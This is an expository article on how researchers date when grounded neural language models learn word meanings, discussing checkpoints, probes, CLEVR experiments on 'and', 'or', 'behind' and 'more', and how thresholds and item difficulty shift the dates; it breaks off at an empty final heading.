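# Dating when a grounded language model learns a word's meaning

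## What it means to date the learning of a word

A grounded language model is a neural network that learns words together with something they refer to, such as images, scenes or actions, whereas a text-only model learns words only from other words. Early in training, a grounded model answers yes-or-no questions about "horse" or "behind" no better than chance; later it may get most of them right. To date the change, researchers save copies of the model during training, test each copy on the word, and find the point where the score passes an agreed threshold. They call that point the word's date of acquisition or, in a phrase from research on children, its age of acquisition.

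Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024) studied a typical case in *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*. Their network receives a computer-drawn picture of cubes, cylinders and spheres and a question such as "Are there more red cubes than metal spheres?", and must give a one-word answer. Nobody defines "more" for the network or marks which part of the picture is a cube. The network learns what it does about "more" because knowing the word helps it answer.

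The scene can be described in text instead of shown in a picture. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) first used transcripts of talk with small children, which included the transcribers' notes on what was happening in the room. They gave each word two entries in the model's vocabulary, one for the notes and one for speech, so that spelling did not link "book" in the notes to "book" in speech. The notes are still text and only stand in for the world, but Wu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with photographs.

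### Steps, epochs, checkpoints and seeds

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which normally start at random values. In one training step, the training program feeds the model a small batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and the number of steps it takes depends on the batch size. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained text-only models on 25.6 million sentence pairs, with 128 pairs per step, so an epoch took 200,000 steps and the full million steps made five epochs.

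A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. Testing doesn't change it, so a researcher can return to it years later with a question that nobody had in mind during training, which isn't possible with a two-year-old child.

A run is one complete training of a model. A single number, the random seed, determines all the random choices in a run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. The same training procedure with a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Wu and colleagues trained with five seeds, varying both the starting weights and the order of the data.

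### What counts as knowing a word

Researchers who study children often assume that knowing a word means being able to tell what it applies to from what it does not. Portelance and colleagues call this the word's external meaning. Its internal meaning is a person's mental representation of the word, which is the main concern of theoretical semantics.

The distinction matters here because of an argument Harnad made in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the system itself, and not just to the people who read its output. He compared a program that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more meaningless symbols. He proposed tying elementary words to categories that the system learns to pick out through its senses.

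*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was aiming only at symbolic AI, the kind of program that follows explicit rules. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the categories. But a date of acquisition does not mark the moment when grounding in his full sense arrives. One of his examples is the ability to look at a horse and call it a horse, not a mule or a donkey. This is external meaning, and a test can date it. But Harnad held that a stock of such names is by itself "just an inert taxonomy", because the names must also combine into statements before they mean anything. A study that dates "horse" by having a model sort pictures therefore dates only the model's ability to sort them.

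The sorting is easy to set up for nouns, but function words, such as "and", "behind" or "more", relate or modify other words instead of naming something a tester could point to in a picture. Their external meaning shows only in how they affect a whole phrase or sentence. For example, the right answer changes when a question asks whether the sphere is in front of the cube instead of behind it, and the tester has little other evidence to use. The question must also include other words, so a wrong answer may come from trouble with "cylinder", or with counting, rather than with the function word.

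Some early experiments seemed to show that children at first take "less" to mean "more". According to Portelance and colleagues, a critic objected in 1974 that those experiments could not distinguish a child who had the wrong meaning for "less" from one who had no meaning for it.

### Two things called a probe

The literature uses "probe" for two different instruments, and they can give different dates for what looks like the same knowledge.

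A probe in the plain sense is a behavioural test in which the researcher asks a checkpoint a question, without training it further, and scores the answer. Portelance and colleagues used yes-or-no questions with sentence patterns that never occur in the training data, to make it harder for a model to pass by repeating a familiar pattern. The result is evidence about external meaning.

A trained probe is a small classifier. The researcher records the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads a sentence, and trains the classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier succeeds, the researcher concludes that the activations contain that information. Probing comes closer to measuring internal meaning, but the classifier also learns during training, so a good score may reflect what the classifier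 learned more than what the model did.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, show how large that problem can be. They trained probes for nine language tasks on text-only models at many points in training, including step 0, when the weights are still random. At step 0, the probes already scored above 60% on two of the tasks, naming parts of speech and identifying which phrases refer to the same thing (on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms). This is probably because an untrained model still gives each word a consistent, if random, set of numbers, which a probe can memorise. The researchers therefore also counted the bits needed to describe each probe together with its errors, which is higher when the probe has to learn most of the task itself, and compared that count with the one for the untrained model.

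Even a sound trained probe may detect information that the model does not use when it answers. A behavioural probe, in contrast, can miss something a model has learned about a word if the question demands more than that. Some studies use both. Wu and colleagues measure how well their models predict a word, and separately fit a "tuned lens", a trained map that turns the activations of a middle layer into word predictions.

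### From a row of scores to a date

Anyone who reports a date has made four choices: which probe to use, how closely to space the checkpoints, what score counts as "learned", and how many runs to train. A harder probe generally gives a later date. The effect of spacing is easiest to see with numbers. Here are invented scores for one model on yes-or-no questions about "behind", where guessing would give 50%:

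| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 50 | 51 | 79 | 85 | 87 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 91 |

Suppose "learned" means 75% correct. A researcher with all ten checkpoints can tell that the model reached that score after epoch 2 and by epoch 3. A colleague who kept only the checkpoints from epochs 2, 6 and 10 sees scores of 51%, 88% and 91%, and can tell only that the model reached 75% between epochs 2 and 6. Drawing a straight line between the first two scores would put the crossing at about epoch 4.6, more than an epoch and a half too late. If the model learned another word between epochs 2 and 6, the colleague could not tell which of the two it learned first. Someone whose earliest checkpoint is from epoch 5 could tell only that the model had already learned the word by then.

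That last situation has come up in practice. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues began with a public set of checkpoints covering two million training steps, the earliest from step 20,000. Scores on many tasks had already levelled off by then. The researchers repeated the early part of training, saved 29 more checkpoints, and found the steepest gains between steps 1,000 and 10,000, before the first public checkpoint.

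Researchers often concentrate their checkpoints early in training, when much of the change happens. Chang and Bergen tested their models at about 200 points, most densely near the start, and Wu and colleagues followed their example. Some studies still use only a few. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) compares eight checkpoints and warns that its measure of how directly a model changes does not show whether the model changes smoothly between them.

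Whether checkpoints are closely spaced also depends on how much training happens between them. Portelance and colleagues tested after every epoch, and each epoch of their data holds 699,989 questions. A model that fails on "behind" at one checkpoint and passes at the next has been trained on 147,409 occurrences of the word in between.

The date also depends on the criterion. In the invented example, raising the mark from 75% to 90% moves the date from epoch 3 to epoch 8 for the same model. A date from a single run applies only to that run, and another seed may give a different date. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that a researcher who averages over seeds has decided, often without noticing, to treat differences between runs as noise rather than something to explain.

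### How researchers date children's words

Many studies of models take their definition of a learning date from research on children, where the evidence comes mostly from parents. The usual instrument is the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, a checklist of several hundred words on which a parent marks the ones the child "understands" or "understands and says". In *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019) used such reports on more than 32,000 children in ten languages. For each word, such as "dog" or "jump", they plotted the share of children who say it at each month of age, which gives a rising curve.

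The age of acquisition is the age at which that curve reaches 50%. Tan, Loukatou and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting ages of acquisition for children's early vocabulary across 27 languages*, computed it from reports on 83,934 children. They fitted a logistic curve to each word, in which the share p of children who know the word depends on age through

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × age.

When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the age of acquisition is −a/b. With invented values of a = −5.4 and b = 0.3 per month, the age of acquisition is 18 months. On the same curve, about 29% of children already say the word at 15 months, so the age of acquisition describes a population and is a poor estimate for many individual children.

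The 50% mark is a convention. The software for Wordbank, the main public archive of the checklists, calculates these ages with a function called *fit_aoa*. Its default threshold is 50%, but users can change it.

Parents can misjudge. The designers of the checklist tried to limit this by asking only about what the child does now, and by having parents recognise words on a list instead of recalling them. Braginsky and colleagues report that vocabulary sizes from the checklists agree well with standardised tests and with direct observation. Understanding is harder for a parent to see than speech, and it gets a separate date. Even so, *Consistency in Early Vocabulary*, a chapter in a book on the Wordbank data, gives a correlation of 0.80 between the dates for understanding and speech across 335 words.

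For children, the learning of a word is dated to the point when half of a population has learned it. Chang and Bergen cite this measure as their precedent, but they apply it to a single model and date learning to the point halfway between chance and the best prediction the model ever reaches for the word. This measures one learner's progress rather than the share of learners who know the word. A closer parallel would be to train the model many times and find when half of the runs pass a probe. Training steps also don't convert into months of childhood, so most comparisons between models and children concern the order in which words are learned, not the dates.

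### Why anyone wants the dates

Theories of language learning disagree about what determines the order in which children learn words. Children understand "and" before "or", "behind" before "in front of", and "more" before "fewer". Nativists, who hold that children are born with some reasoning skills and mature through stages, tend to attribute these gaps to differences between the concepts. Usage-based theories hold that children use general-purpose learning abilities to learn these words from experience, so they should learn the words they hear most often first.

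The two explanations are hard to distinguish in children. Adults say "and" to them far more often than "or", so under either explanation children should learn "and" first. With a model, a researcher can change how often each word occurs in the training data, train again, and see whether the order of learning changes.

Portelance and colleagues are careful about the limits of what a model can prove this way. Their models almost certainly do not learn as children do. A model that learns "or" without built-in logic shows that the word can be learned from examples with some form of feedback, but not whether children learn it that way. The result still seriously weakens any argument that assumes the word can't be learned without innate logic.

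The other reason concerns the models themselves. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott makes a comparison with developmental psychology and argues that a finished model shows what one set of weights can do, but very little about how the weights came to be that way. The usual record of training, the average error over all words, does not help much either, because it combines many things that a model may learn at different times. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which sudden gains in particular skills did not show up in a smooth average and became visible only when the researchers split the error by type of example.

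Biderman and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict what a training run will produce, then intervene during the run, and eventually design training to give models the properties people want. They have some evidence that studying a model partway through training is informative. In earlier work on how models memorise their training data, partly trained copies of a model were better predictors of what the finished model would memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. Evidence of this kind is recent for grounding. Wu and colleagues reviewed the research on whether vision-language models learn to connect words with images without explicit instruction, and found that it had examined only finished models.

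## Yes-or-no questions about scenes, asked after every epoch

The most direct way to find out when a model learns a function word is to keep asking it questions whose answers depend on that word. Portelance and colleagues did this for three pairs of words: "and" and "or", "behind" and "in front of", and "more" and "fewer". In their first experiment, they trained models on an unaltered standard collection of pictures and questions and tested them on all six words after every epoch. The results for "and" and "or" were the strangest. After the second epoch, the models got worse at some of the questions and increasingly interpreted "or" as "one or the other but not both", although the training questions always used it to mean "one or both".

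### The block world

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed the collection, CLEVR, to detect programs that answer questions about pictures without reasoning about them. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

Each picture shows three to ten objects on a grey floor. An object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, small or large, of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. A program places the objects and renders the picture, so it has an exact record of what is where. A second program fills in question templates and works out the answers from that record. It discards some questions so that the possible answers to each type of question are about equally common, which stops a model from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. The training set has 70,000 pictures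 and 699,989 questions. The validation set, for testing a model on pictures it was not trained on, has 15,000 pictures and 149,991 questions.

The six words have fixed meanings in this world. The last two columns, from counts by Portelance and colleagues, show how often each word occurs in the training questions and how often the answer is "yes" or "no" instead of something else, such as a number or a colour.

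| Word | Meaning in CLEVR | Uses in training | Uses with a yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | both conditions hold | 81,506 | 52% |
| or | at least one condition holds | 63,214 | 0% |
| behind | farther from the camera | 147,409 | 38% |
| in front of | nearer to the camera | 147,506 | 38% |
| more | the first group is larger | 11,570 | 100% |
| fewer | the first group is smaller | 11,851 | 100% |

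"Behind" needs a definition because a cube has no front or back. Johnson and colleagues projected the camera's viewing direction onto the floor and counted an object as behind another if it was farther along that direction, even by a millimetre.

The zero for "or" is important later. The word occurs only in counting questions, such as "How many things are blue cubes or small cylinders?" Many of these questions can't show that "or" is inclusive rather than exclusive. That example has the same answer on either reading, because nothing is both a cube and a cylinder. The answers can differ only when an object can belong to both groups, as in "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" A small metal cylinder counts towards the total if "or" is inclusive but not if it is exclusive.

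### A model that answers in four steps

The learner was a MAC (Memory, Attention and Composition) network, which had the best score on CLEVR when the project began. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced the network, which was designed to break a question into a chain of small operations.

An older image-recognition network, ResNet-101, converts each picture into a 14 by 14 grid of regions, each with its own list of numbers, before the MAC network receives it. ResNet-101 had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its weights stay fixed while the MAC network trains. The MAC network's representations of words start as random numbers. A date from this experiment therefore measures how long a model takes to connect words with visual features that ResNet-101 can already extract. A model that also had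 to develop its vision would probably need longer.

A recurrent network then reads the question in both directions and produces one vector for each word in its context, and another for the question as a whole. After that come four reasoning steps (these happen each time the model answers a question and have nothing to do with training steps). Each one works like this:

1. The control unit combines the question with the control vector from the previous reasoning step and compares the result with every word. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the word vectors. If *wₙ* is the vector for word *n* and *aₜₙ* its weight at step *t*, the new control vector is *cₜ* = Σₙ *aₜₙwₙ*. A word with a large weight dominates that step.
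2. The read unit does something similar with the picture. It compares each of the 196 regions with the control vector and with the memory of earlier steps, gives each region a weight, and takes the weighted average.
3. The write unit merges what the read unit found into the memory, which passes to the next step.

After the fourth step, a small classifier takes the final memory and the question vector and picks a one-word answer.

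Hudson and Manning give the example of a question about a purple cylinder, which is identified only by its relation to a sphere in front of a tiny blue block. A three-step version of their model put most of its attention weight first on the block, then on the sphere, and finally on the cylinder. From the outside, "in front" appears to work here as an instruction to move the weight from one region to another.

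Their best version had twelve steps and answered 98.9% of CLEVR's test questions correctly. Portelance and colleagues chose a four-step version, which answered 97.9% correctly, because it is faster to train.

They also argue that the design is too generic to introduce any symbolic bias. The experiment can show that function words are learnable without built-in logic only if this is true. Hudson and Manning, however, credit the same design's success to "strong structural priors". I don't think the two descriptions conflict, since nothing in the network encodes "or" or "behind" in advance, but the structure clearly affects how fast it learns. Hudson and Manning's network reached about 95.5% after three epochs, while the Relation Network had needed the equivalent of 125. When they stopped tying the control vector to the words in the question, training took six times as long to converge. An epoch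 number from a MAC network is therefore weak evidence of when another kind of model would learn the same word.

### Building the probes

The probes use unfamiliar question templates, but every word in them occurs in the training data. For "behind", the template is "Is the X behind the Y?", where X and Y are each "thing", "sphere", "cylinder" or "cube", alone or with one adjective of size, colour or material. A program generates every combination, such as "Is the large sphere behind the brown sphere?", so if the model has trouble with a single content word, such as "cylinder", this affects only a small part of the score.

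For each question, the program searches the validation pictures for matches. A question about "the X" and "the Y" makes sense only if the picture contains exactly one of each. If more than ten pictures qualify, the program picks ten at random. It then works out the right answers from the recorded positions. This gave 24,380 question-picture pairs for "behind" and the same number for "in front of".

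The question "Are there more of the Xs than the Ys?" only works for pictures with at least one X and one Y, and the probes for "more" and "fewer" have 24,420 question-picture pairs each. The template for the connectives is "Are there Xs that are α and β?", or the same with "or", where α and β are properties such as "purple" or "metal". This template works for any picture, so all 1,560 questions have ten pictures each, which gives 15,600 pairs per probe.

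Portelance and colleagues trained five models from different seeds for 25 epochs. Each epoch took nearly 11,000 training steps, with 64 questions per batch. By the end of training, the models answered 97.74% of the ordinary validation questions correctly.

The probe scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (how many of the model's "yes" answers are right) with recall R (how many of the questions that deserve a "yes" get one):

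F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The same calculation works for "no". A model that knows nothing should score close to zero, because it could answer with any word in its vocabulary. But the models learned within a couple of batches that these questions take "yes" or "no". After that, even guessing gives a fairly high F1 score, so a curve has to rise well above zero before it is evidence that the model has learned the word.

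### "And" and "or" in one scene

For an invented scene with four objects, each a different colour, one can ask whether there are red, blue, green or purple things that are "small and metal" or "small or metal".

| Things asked about | What the scene contains | "small and metal?" | "small or metal?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | a small metal sphere | yes | yes if inclusive, no if exclusive |
| blue | a small rubber cube | no | yes |
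| green | a large metal cylinder | no | yes |
| purple | a large rubber cube | no | no |

Only the red sphere distinguishes the inclusive reading of "or" from the exclusive one. Portelance and colleagues excluded such cases from the main score for "or" and separately tracked the proportion of exclusive answers. The blue and green objects distinguish "or" from "and", because a model that confused the two words would get the purple question right but the blue and green ones wrong.

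The five models scored above chance on both words, averaged over the unambiguous questions. But they did better when the right answer was "no", and their scores on questions where it was "yes" fell after the second epoch. For "and", these are questions like the one about the red sphere, and for "or", they are questions like those about the blue cube and the green cylinder. Over the same period, the models began to answer the ambiguous "or" questions differently. They mostly gave the inclusive "yes" at first, as the training data would lead one to expect, but exclusive answers became more common and were the majority in three of the five runs by the end.

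### Did the models weigh one word against the other?

Portelance and colleagues suggest that the models were taking the alternative word into account. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Someone who says "you can have cake or ice cream" could have said "and", and a listener who notices this may conclude that having both is not allowed. On this account, the basic meaning of "or" is inclusive, and the exclusive reading comes from reasoning about what the speaker chose not to say. The models might be doing something similar. If "and" and "or" often call for opposite answers, a model may learn to give opposite answers even where both should get a "yes".

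The explanation is attractive, but it can account for errors in either direction, because it allows the alternative word to make the answers differ where they should agree and to cause confusion where they should differ. It also fits the red sphere poorly. If the models were contrasting the two words there, one answer should move to "no" while the other stays at "yes", but on average over the five runs, both moved towards "no".

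All of the changes after the second epoch are towards "no". A growing tendency to answer "no" to this template would lower the "yes" scores for both words, which would look exactly like a rise of exclusive "or". CLEVR may encourage this tendency. When Johnson and colleagues tested a model given only the questions, without the pictures, it answered 60% of the "are there any" questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspected that longer descriptions more often had the answer "no", because there are fewer large red cubes than red cubes. The probe questions combine conditions in the same way.

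The table of training uses shows zero for "or" because no model was trained on a yes-or-no question containing the word. The models had learned to use "or" to count the members of two groups together, and the probe required them to apply this to a question about whether any such object exists. The table's figure for "and" is 52%, but in the templates that Portelance and colleagues list, the yes-or-no questions with "and" compare two things, as in "Do the cube and the sphere have the same color?" When "and" means that one object meets two conditions, the answer is a number or an attribute. The probe for "and" therefore also combines a meaning and a type of answer that never appeared together in training.

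So the scores may have fallen because the models were adapting more and more closely to the training templates and getting worse at unfamiliar ones, not because they were forgetting what the words meant. About 9% of the training questions contain "or". If the validation set has the same mix, the models would still have answered three quarters of its "or" questions correctly at the end of training, even if all their errors were on those questions.

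Two observations support the authors' reading. The probes for "behind" and "in front of" showed no such gap between "yes" and "no", so the models did not have a general preference for "no". When the researchers retrained the models without any questions containing "and", most of the trouble with "or" went away, although this also removed some 42,000 yes-or-no questions. The presence of "and" in the training data evidently affects how the models handle "or", but it is much less certain that this happens because the models compare alternatives.

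The result still bears on the debate about children. Most of the "or"s that children hear are exclusive, yet in many experiments they understand the word inclusively. The linguist Stephen Crain took this mismatch as evidence of innate logic. The MAC models have no innate logic, yet they show the opposite mismatch, since they are trained on inclusive "or" but give increasingly exclusive answers. A learner can evidently depart from its input for other reasons, including the wording of the test.

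### The spatial and numerical words

The models learned "behind" and "in front of" together, with scores that stayed close within each run and were generally above chance. Children learn "behind" first. Because the two words are almost equally common in CLEVR, the children's order may come from how often they hear each word, though this result does not prove it.

That goes too far on this evidence, because CLEVR leaves out most of what could make "behind" harder than "in front of", or the reverse. Some researchers think that children first understand "behind" as one object hiding another, and that they find both words easier with things that have a front and a back, such as dolls and cars. CLEVR's blocks have no fronts, and all of them are at least partly visible. CLEVR also defines the two words so that whenever X is behind Y, Y is in front of X, which leaves a model trained on these definitions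 no conceptual difference to discover.

The models may also have learned only part of the relation when their scores began to rise. Johnson and colleagues found that earlier models often ignored the second object and treated "in front of" as "in the front half of the picture". The MAC models also did better when the objects were far apart, which is where this shortcut works best. They answered far more of CLEVR's questions correctly than the earlier models, so they can hardly have relied on the shortcut alone, but an early date for "behind" might be when they learned a rough rule about position.

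"More" came slightly before "fewer" and had the higher score overall, though most of the difference came from scenes where the two groups were equal in number. Frequency can't explain the lead, since "fewer" is slightly more common in the training data. But Johnson and colleagues found in 2016 that most of the models they tested on CLEVR did better on "less" than on "more", which they attributed to differences between the question templates. A small lead like this is therefore weak evidence that one concept is harder than the other.

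### What to do with a curve that falls

Portelance and colleagues compare whole curves and set no score that counts as "learned", so strictly speaking they report an order of learning, not dates. This was probably wise for "and" and "or", because different rules can give different dates for the same curve. Suppose a model's accuracy on "yes" questions with "or" is 70% after the first epoch, 82% after the second and 78% after the third, then falls to 68% and stays there. If the date is the first epoch with a score of at least 75%, the model learned "or" by epoch 2. If the model must also stay above 75%, it never learned the word. Under Chang and Bergen's halfway rule, the threshold is 66%, midway between chance (50%) and the best score (82%), and the date is epoch 1.

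All of these rules assume that a model's grasp of a word only improves, and they give different dates when it doesn't. With "or", the model may also have changed its interpretation instead of forgetting the word. A date for inclusive "or" and a later date for exclusive "or" would describe such a model better than a single date. The checkpoints are also too far apart to show much about how the score rises, because a peak at the second epoch leaves only one earlier score.

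### Later work on logical and spatial words

Quantifiers, which are words and phrases such as "some" or "at least four", have been studied most carefully. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) review experiments in which a network receives a list of objects with their properties and a sentence containing a made-up word, such as "gleeb of the dots are red", and learns to judge whether the sentence is true. The network isn't given a picture, so vision can't delay the date when it learns the word. In a 2019 study, they ran 30 trials and recorded when accuracy on new examples reached 95% and stayed there. The networks regularly learned "at least 4" before "at least 6 or at most 2".

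These meanings differ in monotonicity. If at least four dots are red, adding another red dot can't make the sentence false. With "at least 6 or at most 2", adding a third red dot makes a true sentence false, and adding a sixth makes it true again. Simple quantifiers in the world's languages seem not to have such meanings, and the paper's proposed explanation is that such meanings are harder to learn.

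In 2025 Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld extended the comparison to a wide range of quantifiers and replaced the threshold with the area under the loss curve, which measures the model's total error over a fixed amount of training. More monotone quantifiers had smaller areas. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) report in *Cognitive Thermometers* that the order was largely the same for LSTMs and transformers, two very different kinds of network. The area gives every word a score, even one that never reaches 95%, but it doesn't date when the model learned the word. A model that learned a word early and then got worse could have the same area as one that learned it slowly.

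Some grounded models never learn the meanings of certain spatial words, so there is no date to report. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) describes 24 CLIP-style models, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. They were trained from scratch on 373,528 annotated pictures, and in some conditions every caption stated a true spatial relation. Accuracy on "left" and "right" averaged 50.04%, which is chance level, and did not improve as more of the captions stated relations. The paper attributes this to the training method, which never forces a model to separate two words that occur in nearly identical contexts. A MAC network does have to separate "behind" from "in front of", because confusing them leads to wrong answers. CLIP-style training can succeed on simpler data. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation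 Data* (2026), small models learned "left" and "right" from one-dimensional scenes with one or two objects, and could apply the words to new pairs of objects.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have dated when a model that learns from pictures learns the meaning of "not", "and" or "or". Recent work tests models after training instead. *NegVQA* (2025) found serious weaknesses with negation in 20 vision-language models, *Logic Unseen* (2025) includes "and" and "or" among its test categories, and *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) compares "all" with "some".

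The closest thing to a date for "not" comes from text-only models. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2, which are copies of the model saved throughout its training. They used pairs of prompts with and without a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked which of two continuations the model preferred. Accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. Yet from an early stage, adding the negation usually shifted the model's preference in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer. In the finished model, the shift was in the right direction for 97.8% of the pairs, while only 54.0% of the answers to negated prompts were correct. Part of the reason is that some of the later layers promote words that commonly go with the negated one,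 such as "frog" after "amphibian". Disabling the attention in those layers raised accuracy to 68.7%. OLMo 2 therefore learned "not" early in training if the criterion is the direction of the shift, but had still not learned it when training ended if the criterion is 75% correct answers.

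## How the difficulty of a probe changes the date it gives

The choice of scenes can move a date as much as the choice of criterion. A model may judge "behind" correctly when two blocks are far apart before it can do so when they nearly touch, which gives the word two dates. A single reported date depends on the proportion of each kind of scene in the probe, which researchers often haven't chosen deliberately.

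### Near and far, many and few

Portelance and colleagues recorded how demanding each of their CLEVR questions was. For "behind" and "in front of", they measured the straight-line distance between the centres of the two objects, rounded to a whole number. At a distance of 1, one object probably hides part of the other, and 8 is the maximum distance in a CLEVR picture. Scores on both words rose clearly with distance. With the same checkpoints and criterion, a probe with distant pairs should therefore give earlier dates for both words than a probe with close pairs.

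The researchers took this slope as evidence that the models had learned graded meanings instead of the sharp rule that generated the training answers. But a model that had learned the sharp rule and had only rough estimates of position would show the same slope, because a small error in position changes the answer only when the objects are close. The researchers acknowledge that their probes can't show where the slope comes from. A late date for close pairs may therefore mark when the model's estimates of position became precise enough for those pairs, long after it had connected the word with the right relation.

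Distance is also an imperfect measure of difficulty here, because CLEVR's rule for "behind" depends only on depth. Two blocks at opposite edges of a picture can be far apart but at almost the same depth. Sorting the questions by difference in depth would probably separate the easy ones from the hard ones better.

For "more" and "fewer", the measure was the difference in number between the two groups. The models did better as the difference grew. Whenever the groups differed in number, the models answered more than 75% of the questions correctly, whether the right answer was "yes" or "no". When the groups were equal, the right answer to both questions was "no", and the models scored below chance.

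The models scored below chance on ties, so they must have leaned towards "yes", since guessing evenly would have got half of them right. A general preference for "yes" can't be the whole explanation, because they did well on unequal groups where the answer was "no". They may have taken "more" to mean "at least as many" and "fewer" to mean "at most as many", or they may have said "yes" whenever the numbers were too close to tell apart.

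The ties also produced most of the lead "more" had over "fewer". When Portelance and colleagues left them out, the two words scored almost equally high, and "more" came only slightly earlier.

The researchers' first explanation was that the training questions contained a competing expression. CLEVR also includes questions about whether there is an "equal" or "same" number of two things, and the answer for ties is "yes". They removed all such questions from the training data and trained five new models. These models scored higher on "fewer" and did better on unequal groups, but they still failed on ties. The researchers then searched the training data and found that "more" and "fewer" rarely occurred with equal groups, and only in complicated questions. One such question was whether the big cyan blocks in front of a certain object outnumbered the blue cylinders, in a picture with neither.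 The scarcity of simple questions about ties is a plausible cause, but nobody has confirmed it by adding such questions to the training data and training again.

The share of ties in a probe can determine whether a model gets a date at all. Suppose a model answers 85% of the unequal cases correctly and 30% of the ties. If one question in five is a tie, it scores 74%, so by a 75% criterion it has not yet learned "more". If the probe had no ties, the model would score 85% and would have met the criterion earlier in training.

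### A worked example of difficulty

A simple formula shows how far difficulty can move a date. It is an illustration and is not fitted to any data. Let θ be the model's ability with a word and b the difficulty of an item, meaning one question with its picture. The probability of a right answer to a yes-or-no item is

p = 0.5 + 0.5 · σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. The first 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. Suppose ability grows steadily, θ = −4 + 0.4 × epoch, and "learned" means 75% correct. The score reaches 75% when θ = b, so the date is epoch (b + 4) / 0.4.

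| Difficulty b | Score before training | Score after epoch 25 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 94% | 100% | already passed at the start |
| −2 | 56% | 100% | epoch 5 |
| 0 | 51% | 100% | epoch 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | epoch 15 |
| 8 | 50% | 56% | none within 25 epochs |

Every row describes the same model learning the same word at the same rate. The hardest items are at the floor, where the score barely responds to learning. Anyone who used only those items would conclude that the model had learned almost nothing in 25 epochs. The easiest items are at the ceiling, where the score has little room to rise. A network with random weights can't know "behind", so if one scored 94% in practice, the test could probably be passed without knowing the word.

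The same arithmetic applies when comparing words. If the items for one word have an average difficulty of b = 0 and those for another average b = 2, the model will seem to learn the second word about five epochs later, even if it learned both at the same time.

A probe that mixes easy and hard items can give a date that describes none of them. Suppose half the items have b = −2 and half have b = 8. The average score reaches 75% at epoch 17.5, when the model gets nearly all of the easy items right and is still guessing on the hard ones. The average rises only from about 74% to 76% between epochs 12.5 and 22.5, and real scores can fluctuate by nearly that much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that accuracy on one science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. Variation of that size could put the 75% crossing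 anywhere from about epoch 13 to epoch 22.

Formulas of this kind come from educational testing, where they go by the name of item response theory. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied one to the checkpoints of text-only models. Their version has no guessing floor, and it gives each item a second number, a, for how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models:

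p = σ(a(θ − b)).

They estimated a and b from the results of 102 language models. An item gives the most information about a model when its difficulty equals the model's ability, so they chose new items for each checkpoint according to how well it was doing. In a simulated training run, the most informative items were very easy at the beginning and very hard at the end. On real checkpoints, with only ten items per benchmark, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with training progress, compared with 0.48 for an earlier way of choosing items.

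A researcher with five runs of one small network doesn't have a hundred other models from which to estimate difficulty, but with grounded probes, the program that builds the scenes also records the depths and the numbers of objects. The researcher can use these as a first estimate of difficulty, as long as they turn out to affect the scores.

### Chance and answer bias

Chance level is the score a model would get without knowing the word. For yes-or-no questions, it is 50% only if the two answers are equally common. In the invented probe for "more", one question in five is a tie, for which the right answer is "no", and the rest are evenly divided between "yes" and "no". A model that always answers "no" would therefore score 60%.

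A model can raise its F1 score on one answer without learning anything, by giving that answer more often. If half of the right answers are "yes", a model that guesses at random gets an F1 score of 0.50 on "yes", while a model that always says "yes" gets 0.67. Reporting the scores for "yes" and "no" separately reveals the bias, because the model that always says "yes" scores zero on "no".

A fixed mark such as 75% also means different things on different tests. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare several ways to put scores on a common scale. One of them subtracts the chance level c from the score y and divides by the room above it:

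r = (y − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if y is below c.

On a yes-or-no test, 75% correct becomes 0.5. With four options, 75% becomes 0.67, and 62.5% is enough for 0.5. A criterion of r = 0.5 therefore treats the two tests more evenly. The drawback is that the definition sets every score below chance to zero, which would have hidden the failure on ties, the most useful clue in the CLEVR results.

### How two studies of "most" graded their scenes

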